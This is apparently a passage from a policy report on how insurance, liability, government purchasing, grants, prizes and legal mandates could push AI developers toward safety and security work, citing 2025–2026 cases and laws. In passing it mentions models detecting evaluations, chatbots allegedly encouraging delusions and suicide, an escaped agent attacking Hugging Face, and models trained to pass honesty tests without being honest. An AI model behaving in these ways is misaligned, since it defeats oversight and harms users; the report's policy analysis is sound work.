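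According to Trout, cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require protections such as multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. Schwarcz and Wolff suggest, however, that requiring it is not enough, since a company can adopt it and forget to switch it on for old accounts.

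AI may be easier to test than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, but nobody could test a reactor by trying to melt it down. However, models now detect tests more often, so an insurer would also need the kind of inside access that METR has.

Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If an insurer charges more as a developer deploys its models more widely, the developer has to account for some of the future harm now, which could slow a reckless race. This is a good argument that crude premiums would limit how much AI companies do, but it doesn't show that they would make the companies more careful. In the invented example, the $1 billion premium would stop many projects, including some that would have been worthwhile with proper precautions, and those that went ahead would be no safer.

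Both sides could learn a lot from comparing the premiums paid by two similar developers with very different safety practices. If the premiums are nearly the same, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about the market. No such comparison exists yet for frontier AI.

### A compulsory scheme for catastrophes

Trout proposes requiring AI developers to carry insurance only for catastrophic harm, because customers and ordinary liability already give them some reason to prevent smaller accidents. A specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, so that it could afford expertise. Trout prefers a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. If the industry did not form one, the government could create a joint underwriting company, in which insurers pool their money to offer cover that is otherwise unavailable.

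Trout would also ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. A captive moves money from one part of the business to another, so it gives no outsider a reason to check the parent's work.

If AI developers formed a mutual insurer, they would all help pay for a disaster caused by any one member, so each would have a reason to insist that its rivals took care. American law exempts insurers from much federal antitrust law, as long as they don't organise a boycott. Members might therefore be able to agree on safety standards through their insurer, although a shared decision to delay new models would probably still attract lawsuits.

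Supporters of private oversight disagree about whether insurers would do it better than licensed verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) objects to licensed verifiers because developers would choose who judges them. Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model risks its own money. This gives insurers an advantage over auditors, who are paid either way. But an insurer only cares about losses up to its policy limit, and one that wants to win customers quickly may charge too little for the risk.

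No insurer could cover the worst cases in full. A mutual of six developers would depend on its members' wealth, and a disaster large enough to bankrupt one might ruin the rest by turning the public against AI. Trout concedes that pooling is not very effective for such risks, but defends the scheme because it would encourage inspections and research. On that reasoning, a policy worth far less than the possible harm could still be useful if it were large enough to make the insurer pay for good engineers.

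Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance alone will probably not make companies account for the harm they cause. If courts cannot make a developer pay, its insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to inspect. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made some developers liable, and the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

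Trout wants strict liability for AI catastrophes. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by hiring lawyers to show that its customer was careful, or by keeping evidence hidden. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, so it could not learn from the attack. Strict liability removes disputes over fault, but not over who caused the harm. It would also give up the advantage Shavell found in negligence when companies have limited assets, which is one reason to combine it with compulsory insurance.

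### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power is Trout's best precedent because, like AI, it has a few large operators and a small chance of an enormous accident. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting company, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, cover different risks. The insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model how accidents might happen. Critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, while each plant produces more energy.

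Insurers also seem to have judged the danger well with very little data. By the 1970s they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, those rates would mean an incident every four years and every 200 years, respectively. Trout finds that the insurers' estimate, unlike the government's, was the right order of magnitude. This is evidence that insurers can sometimes price a risk without a long record of losses.

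The nuclear case is weaker evidence that insurers made the plants safer. A government regulator could shut down a dangerous plant, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sent its own inspectors, and every operator feared the public reaction to an accident at any plant. Nobody has separated the insurers' contribution from these other causes, and Trout writes as an advocate.

Nuclear insurance arose partly from government action. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident, but it also caps their liability. Insurers therefore know their maximum loss, and the public bears the risk above it. Reactors also change slowly enough for an inspector's knowledge to stay useful for years, while a frontier AI developer may replace its best model within months. The precedent supports compulsory insurance alongside a strong regulator,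 but gives little support for using insurance in place of one.

### The insurance market in 2026

Insurers have so far been quicker to exclude AI from coverage than to supervise it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a business's general liability policy. The second removes coverage only for defamation and similar harms, and the third only for injury and damage from products and finished work.

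Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings of AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There had been none a year earlier. A filing allows an insurer to use the exclusion but does not show how many customers' policies contain it.

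An AI exclusion in an insurance policy leaves a business with the loss, which may make it choose its AI tools more carefully, but doesn't reward safety work. Under the broadest form, a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project, however reliable the tool was. When insurers began to exclude cyber risks from general policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes found no state-approved equivalent for AI.

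Some insurance for AI risks is available. Trout names AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as start-ups competing to provide it or to help other insurers price it. AIUC has also published a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, so that a company can have its agents audited and insured under the same requirements. The start-ups mainly help young AI companies reassure cautious business customers, which is useful but extends the part of the market where customers already demand safety.

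The developers themselves have more trouble getting insured. Trout reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance, because insurers were unwilling to cover lawsuits worth billions of dollars. Those suits concerned much smaller harms than the catastrophes in Trout's proposal, so insurers are unlikely to act as private regulators of the worst risks if insurance is voluntary.

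Insurers' main difficulty is that they don't know which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and struggled on five more. Copying the checks that cyber insurers use may not help much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), which includes an interview with Erin Kenneally, reports that standard cyber protections made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, so it benefits if they think their current methods are inadequate.

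Sharkey and Abraham are more hopeful in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They predict that worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated, since many existing policies cover it without mentioning it, and dedicated AI policies should grow as cyber insurance did. American cyber insurance is now a $16.5 billion business. They may well be right about growth, but Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint is that the cyber insurance market grew without making its customers much safer.

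### The states' suits against OpenAI

Governments can bring lawsuits that individual victims would not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

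The states' involvement makes one of Shavell's four conditions, the chance that a company escapes suit, more favourable to liability. A family may lack the money for a long case against a rich company, or may not know that other families have had the same experience. An attorney general can combine many complaints and demand the company's records. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason to prevent such harms than if it faced only private suits, and it is large enough to pay substantial damages.

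How much liability strengthens the incentive to do safety work depends on the courts, which have not yet ruled. The states will have to deal with hard questions of causation, since a person in crisis may have been in danger before opening the chatbot. The threat of lawsuits may have contributed to OpenAI's protections for children, but parents, journalists and legislators were also pressing for them.

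Claims that a company misled the public also have limits. OpenAI could reduce its legal risk from them by making ChatGPT safer, but also by promising less. Most of the alleged victims used the product or were close to someone who did. A company attacked by an escaped agent, as Hugging Face was, would need a different legal argument, because its losses would not come from believing what OpenAI told its customers.

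## Government as customer and funder

To increase safety and security work without suing or commanding anyone, a government can buy only from companies that meet a standard, pay for research, or lower the cost of the work through tax relief. A company can turn down the contract or the grant, but it must keep to the terms of any contract it signs.

Governments have a self-interested reason to set security terms, because their suppliers hold government secrets. Mitch and colleagues point out that such rules in the United States exist to protect the state's own information rather than to correct a market failure. The public benefits if a supplier responds by securing its whole business, but gains little from a separate, well-guarded system built for officials.

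### What suppliers must do, and who checks

A clause in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), requires companies that hold sensitive but unclassified military information to use security controls from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. Companies that sell cloud computing to federal agencies go through a different scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP).

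| | Defence contractors (DFARS) | Cloud providers (FedRAMP) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the supplier must do** | Apply the standard's controls wherever it keeps the information | Meet a low, moderate or high set of controls, depending on how much harm a breach would do |
| **Who checks** | Mostly the supplier itself, with some government assessments | An accredited outside assessor, followed by regular scans for weaknesses |
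| **What it can lose** | Its eligibility for contracts | Its authorisation, and with it the agencies' business |
| **Known weaknesses** | A 2019 audit found that contractors applied the controls inconsistently | Slow approvals led some agencies to use services without authorisation |

The 2019 audit covered a sample of contractors that had certified their own compliance. Auditors found missing multi-factor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. In a hypothetical case, the controls cost a contractor $1 million, and the penalty if auditors catch it without them is $10 million. If the chance of an audit is 5%, the expected penalty is only $500,000, so a contractor that cares only about money will certify compliance without putting the controls in place. The chance of an audit would have to exceed 10% for compliance to be cheaper.

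Prosecutors can raise that chance. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 between the Justice Department and companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms but had not done enough to meet them.

The Pentagon's main answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many contractors to get a certificate from an independent assessor. This requirement was due to begin on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research suggested that the requirement would drive many firms out of defence work when the military urgently needed their innovations. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that there were too few assessors.

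Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and that over half supported the pause. This support is unsurprising because the respondents were contractors who would have had to pay for certification. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

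The pause may not undo much of the work under way. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most contractors were still seeking certification or already had it, and their security spending had barely changed. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments. Contractors may also be spending because they expect the requirement to return, in which case the threat of a rule is still leading them to do the work. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, covers two other industry surveys with findings similar to the problem the auditors found in 2019.

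### Rules for buying AI

Some federal purchasing rules for AI are becoming stricter, while others are being loosened. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement that software producers attest to secure development practices before agencies used their products. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The replacement policy, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), makes each agency head responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. Agencies can now match their security requirements to the risk, but suppliers no longer face a single government-wide requirement.

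The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has added a contract clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the law firm Wiley explains its terms in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It applies when a language model is an important part of what the government is buying and handles government data. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, check its subcontractors carefully and pass the terms on to those that develop, deploy or run the model. The clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service.

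The GSA AI clause is meant to protect government data, so it gives developers little new reason to protect other people the same model might harm. It also does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only on its own internal systems. Even so, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to an earlier draft, including to its possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

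Congress has been more ambitious in defence. Section 1513 of the defence act passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it buys, and to add it to the defence procurement rules (DFARS). The framework would bind companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the Pentagon must weigh the benefits against any slowdown in AI development, and that Congress set no deadline for the requirements. Such rules can take two to four years or longer to come into force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Developers could release several generations of models in that time. A separate framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon develops or buys is due by June 2027 and must include security requirements (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*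 (2025)).

### An authorisation scheme for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues propose extending FedRAMP from cloud services to the companies that build AI models. A developer can currently offer its model to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of controls to the systems where it builds the model. An intruder could therefore tamper with the model before it reaches the protected cloud.

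Their scheme, called SecureAI, would work as follows:

1. The FedRAMP office decides how much harm a compromised model could do, given the data it would handle and the decisions it would inform.
2. The developer chooses an accredited outside assessor to test its security.
3. The developer submits a plan showing how it meets the required controls.
4. If the office is satisfied, it authorises agencies to use the model for a set period, such as two years.
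5. The developer keeps scanning for weaknesses, reports incidents and undergoes new assessments after major changes.

A developer that failed to fix a problem could lose its authorisation. The required protection would follow RAND's security levels:

| Tier | Examples of data the model would handle | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
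| High | Secret and Top Secret material | SL5 |

The top tier would require a level of protection that no frontier developer has reached. If the ratings reported in December 2026 are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 and would not qualify for the moderate tier either. Officials would have to do without the best models for sensitive work, help pay for better security, or grant exceptions. The suspension of CMMC suggests that they would be tempted to grant exceptions when the military badly wanted a product.

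A developer could also refuse to take part. If meeting a tier cost $300 million a year and government sales brought in $50 million of profit, the developer would do better to give up the sales. If it already had most of the controls and needed to spend only $20 million more, it would accept, but the scheme would add only $20 million of work. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth $200 million, a tiny fraction of the company's valuation. A contract of that size can pay for better access controls, but not for SL5 if Ladish's guess at its cost is right.

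Mitch and colleagues recognise this limit and rate the scheme medium for both security and compliance in their comparison of four approaches. They had planned to build it on one of the memoranda the budget office withdrew in January, so it would now need a new basis.

### A buyer that wants fewer restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government can use its purchasing power against a developer's own limits on its models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and when talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

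The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, finding no meaningful threat to national security and calling the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national security work that the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

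The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

The Pentagon has a serious argument. An army that depends on a tool needs to know the supplier will not weaken it during an operation, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how a country defends itself. But a use of AI can be lawful simply because legislators have not yet thought about it. If AI makes it cheap to watch millions of people at once, old surveillance laws may permit far more than legislators intended.

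Whoever is right, the penalty went well beyond the loss of one customer, because it also affected defence contractors that might have used Claude. Other developers now have a reason to drop similar limits before they negotiate. The government could also demand excellent protection for model weights, since it would not want a foreign state to steal a model it relied on. Purchasing may therefore be a better tool for security work, where the government's interest as a customer is close to the public's, than for limits on what the government may do.

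### Paying for research

Public grants can support work that no customer wants, and the funder can insist that researchers publish it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, runs the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. In February 2026 the British government put the total at more than £27 million and said the fund had supported some 60 projects in eight countries. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the topics range from cryptography to cognitive science. Some of this money probably brings in mathematicians and psychologists who would otherwise have studied something else.

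Part of the fund comes from industry, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. OpenAI said its contribution would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted. The arrangement lets a company fund research without choosing it, which should make the results more independent than work by its own staff.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of research into mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The US National Science Foundation, with philanthropic partners, started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its first awards, in 2023, came to $10.9 million and paid for research on how to design and test learning systems so that they stay within safe limits. These sums are small next to the $1.85 billion that private donors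 expected to give in 2026.

### Prizes and tax relief

A prize pays only for results, so officials need not know in advance which method will work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years through its AI Cyber Challenge for tools that automatically find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The systems also found 18 real flaws.

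The finalists in DARPA's contest had to release their systems as open-source software, so anyone could use what the prize money paid for. Entrants normally pay their own costs, which favours rich companies, but DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each to take part. The contest was easy to judge because a program either contains a planted flaw or doesn't. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a capable model is honest, and a large prize for passing a poor test would reward people for training models to pass the test rather than to be honest.

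Tax relief leaves the choice of project to the company. American companies can already claim a tax credit for research, whether it makes models safer or more powerful, so the credit lowers the cost of both. A credit is also worth less to a company with no taxable profit, which must save it for later years.

Larry Clinton, head of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes narrower help. Companies that met a recognised security standard would earn benefits suited to their business, such as government contracts for defence firms or lighter regulation for regulated companies. Tax incentives, grants and cost-sharing would go to small firms and operators of critical infrastructure that lack capital. The alliance's members would receive some of these benefits, but the proposal directs cash to the organisations least able to pay for security themselves.

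### When a subsidy adds work

A subsidy adds nothing if the recipient would have done the same work anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on safety research, and a government offers to pay 20% of the cost. If the developer raises its spending to $110 million, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of additional work, or $2.20 for each added dollar. If the government instead paid 20% of any spending above $100 million, the developer would have the same incentive to spend each dollar above that amount, and the same extra work would cost the government $2 million.

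To do that, officials would have to know what the developer had planned, and the developer has an incentive to understate it. The simpler version of the American research credit uses past spending as a substitute for planned spending. It is worth 14% of what a company spends above half its average for the previous three years. If the developer had averaged $100 million, the credit on $110 million would be $8.4 million. It would have received $7 million of that without increasing its spending.

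The effect is even harder to measure when a subsidy covers only safety work, because a company can relabel existing work as safety work. For example, a team that makes an agent follow instructions improves both safety and the product.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compares small firms that ranked just above the funding line for US Department of Energy research grants with firms that ranked just below it. The two groups should have been about equally promising. A first grant of $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Later grants of $1 million had much less effect. The first grants seem to have helped firms test ideas they could not otherwise afford to test.

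A grant should add more at a university, a small security firm or a water utility than at a frontier developer, which has more money and is more likely to use the grant in place of its own spending. Even at those organizations, extra funding cannot immediately increase the number of experts. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much American government research spending had gone into higher pay for scientists, and that standard estimates of its benefits might be 30% to 50% too high as a result. If a fund hires an alignment researcher away from another safety project, the public gains only the difference in value between the two projects. Grants that train new people or draw them from other fields avoid this problem.

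The Alignment Project could test how much its grants add by tracking the researchers it narrowly turned down. If most of them did the same work with other funding, the institute would do better to fund projects that companies and donors had already refused.

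## Legal duties to disclose, meet standards and accept inspection

A developer can turn down a government contract, but it can avoid a law only by leaving the market the law covers. A law can therefore apply to careless companies that would never volunteer for an audit. How much it changes their behaviour depends on what it requires and how well authorities enforce it.

### How a mandate changes a company's choice

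A mandate works in four steps:

1. A law or a regulator sets a requirement, such as testing each new model for help with biological weapons.
2. Someone checks, for instance by inspecting the company, reading its reports or listening to its staff.
3. If the company has broken the rule, there is some chance that the check reveals it and that the authorities can prove it.
4. The company then pays a fine, loses a licence or suffers bad publicity.

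As with the defence contractor's controls, complying saves money if it costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two months of extra testing would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and that its revenue is $30 billion a year. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, skipping the tests is cheaper even if the developer is certain to be caught. If the fine is 3% of revenue, or $900 million, testing is cheaper once the chance of paying the fine exceeds about 11%. If a regulator could suspend the product, costing the developer $5 billion in profit, that threshold would fall to a 2% chance of suspension.

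Many regulators let a company correct a breach before they punish it. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a company deliberately put off complying until it is caught. If compliance costs $100 million a year and inspectors come every three years, a company that starts complying only after the first inspection could save up to $300 million.

### What a minimum standard does to safety

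Economic models of minimum standards mostly assume that the authorities catch and punish every breach, as does Tsoy's model of travel agencies that use a chatbot. In the earlier example, each agency wanted 100 safety data points, including any the provider supplied. The table shows the effect of a legal minimum if each point cost an agency $1,000 and the provider supplied none.

| Legal minimum | Points the agency buys | Cost of data | Cost of accidents | Total |
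|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 150 | 150 | $150,000 | $67,000 | $217,000 |
| 400 | 400 | $400,000 | $25,000 | $425,000 |

A minimum of 80 points changes nothing because the agencies already exceed it. A minimum of 150 cuts accidents by a third and raises an agency's costs by only about 8%. The increase is small because the agency had stopped buying data when one more item barely paid for itself. A modest minimum is therefore a cheap way to protect outsiders whom the accidents also hurt. But if the chatbot saves the agency $400,000 a year in other costs, a minimum of 400 makes the chatbot not worth using, so the agency drops it.

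A minimum for the provider must be much higher than one for an agency to affect accidents, because the provider's data are less relevant to each agency. If 2,500 of the provider's data points improve safety as much as 50 of an agency's own, requiring the provider to supply 2,500 leads each agency to buy 50 fewer. The chatbots are then no safer, although the industry may save money because the provider does the work once for everybody. Safety improves only when the provider must supply more than 10,000 points, and a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

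Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard can make products less safe. In their economic model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue, then the developer does some safety work, and then the specialist adds more. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's costs equal the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

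If they share revenue equally and face no rules, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A law that requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 lets the developer do nothing, even though the product was already safer than that. The specialist then has to reach 0.49 alone, and still makes a tiny profit by doing so. Without the law, the specialist would add only 0.25 however little the developer did, so the developer would lose revenue by doing nothing. The table gives the model's results for an equal split.

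| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

Safety can fall further. Under the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety from 0.50 to 0.38, while a minimum of 0.37 would have no effect.

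Suitable rules for both companies would double safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies could not get the same result by promising each other, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, since a law makes their partners keep an agreement they would otherwise break.

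Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. Two assumptions seem to matter most. First, Tsoy's agencies pay the same price for every data point, so they top up the provider's work to a fixed total whether or not the law requires it. A weak minimum therefore gives the provider no new reason to leave the work to them. Second, Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so the more work it leaves to its customers, the less it can charge. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares of the revenue in advance, so the developer can do less without giving up part of its share.

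A developer that trains a model and then sets a price for access is closer to Tsoy's provider, while one that agrees in advance to share revenue with a hospital software company is closer to Laufer and colleagues' developer. Both results are mathematical, and neither paper tests them on real companies. They still give a reason to be wary of rules that cover only the businesses that apply AI, because such rules let the developer leave safety work to those businesses, which a standard that also binds the developer would prevent.

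### Security rules in older industries

Real regulators miss many breaches. In a RAND study, Mitch and colleagues examined how American security rules work in practice. They count seven regimes, although one of their tables lists eight because it includes FedRAMP, the scheme for cloud suppliers. Five of the regimes apply to whole industries, not just government suppliers.

| Industry | Why the regime arose | How it works | A known weakness |
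|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Thieves or saboteurs could endanger the people who live or work near a plant | High-risk plants wrote security plans to meet 18 goals, and officials reviewed the plans | Officials left the cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than a decade |
| Electricity | Repeated blackouts showed that one weak company could endanger the whole grid | An industry body writes standards, which the government approves and enforces | The standards left out some of the best practices for cybersecurity |
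| Nuclear power | An accident could release radioactive material | A federal regulator licenses and inspects plants | The study names no comparable failure |
| Health records | Patients' records were moving to computers | Health providers and insurers assess their risks, and officials investigate breaches and complaints | Officials have too few investigators |
| Payment cards | Fraud was widespread, and one careless merchant could expose others | An industry council sets detailed rules, and assessors scan networks | Some scanners missed known flaws, so insecure firms received certificates |

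Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs capable leadership, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Companies complied less and left more gaps in their security where one of these was missing or weak.

An oversight body needs legal power as well as staff. The electricity industry's own body ran a voluntary scheme for decades, but some companies did not fully follow its standards. It asked for legal backing, and Congress gave it the power to impose penalties in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The industry's experts kept their role in writing the standards, which supports the case for private oversight backed by law. Health regulators had legal power but too few staff. Between 2010 and 2023 their investigative staff shrank by 30%, at one point to 60 people for more than a million organisations. There are so few frontier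 AI developers that a regulator could know each one well if it could hire the experts.

Requirements can specify exactly what a company must do or only what it must achieve. A security manager told researchers that exact rules for protecting classified information were easier to follow. But a rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for a single laboratory on an open university campus, where locks and guards on the building would work better. A rule requiring only that sites keep intruders out allows for this, but officials then have to judge each site's plan.

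Self-reporting was a poor form of verification. Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When they began to audit a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. Military auditors later found much the same among defence contractors.

The regimes mostly use enforcement to get problems fixed and save severe punishments for serious or repeated violations. A nuclear plant cannot operate without its licence, so the threat of losing it is powerful even if the regulator seldom revokes one. Health regulators publish a list, known as the "wall of shame", of data breaches affecting more than 500 people.

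The researchers could not say which regime produces the best security, because too little data is public. Their evidence shows where companies failed to comply, but companies that comply may still suffer breaches. Nobody has evidence on these security rules comparable to Boomhower's on Texas oil drillers.

### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security at AI developers. Their ratings are judgements based on the older regimes, published research and 17 interviews, relatively few of which were with current employees of AI companies.

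| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The researchers do not recommend a single option. They think compulsory standards may be justified if policymakers believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a milder view of the danger would favour the lighter options. Certification would cost developers less and draw on their expertise, but an industry body would have little power over a company that refused to join. Self-regulation would depend on commercial incentives, which have so far not led developers to adopt the protection they need against hostile states.

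The compulsory version, SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress. An institute within the Commerce Department would sort developers into three tiers by how much computing their models took to train. Developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would face the strictest rules. They would have to write a security plan, report significant incidents within 72 hours and undergo regular audits. Government hackers, perhaps from the National Security Agency, would try to break in, which would solve the problem Ladish raised of finding testers as skilled as a hostile state's hackers.

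If a company failed, the institute would first give it time to correct its faults, such as 30 days for a critical one. If it still did not comply, fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion would reach that limit of $600 million after about four months. The institute could also stop it from training or releasing models, which a company racing its competitors would probably fear more.

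Even this plan would not guarantee the strongest protection. It is meant to defend against states, but its performance standards aim for roughly SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale, while the companion scheme for government suppliers would require SL5 for secret material. Enforceable standards would probably raise security above what developers buy for themselves, but how far would depend on the level officials chose.

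### The duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers, much like the larger group in California |
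| **Main duties** | Document the model and, if it is among the most capable, test it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure it | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
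| **Enforceable from** | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 leaves each large developer to write its own safety framework but makes it illegal not to follow it. The developer may change the framework, but must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. This addresses the unannounced changes to promises that *Silent Revision* set out to detect, though a developer can still weaken its framework openly. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, an area where customers apply no pressure.

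SB 53's $1 million fine is too small to make a large developer delay a valuable model. It is more likely to make the developer publish a document, which costs little. The law probably has more effect through disclosure than through the fine, since investors, journalists and people suing the developer can use its published framework against it. The law does not require an outside audit, so outsiders must still rely largely on the developer's own account.

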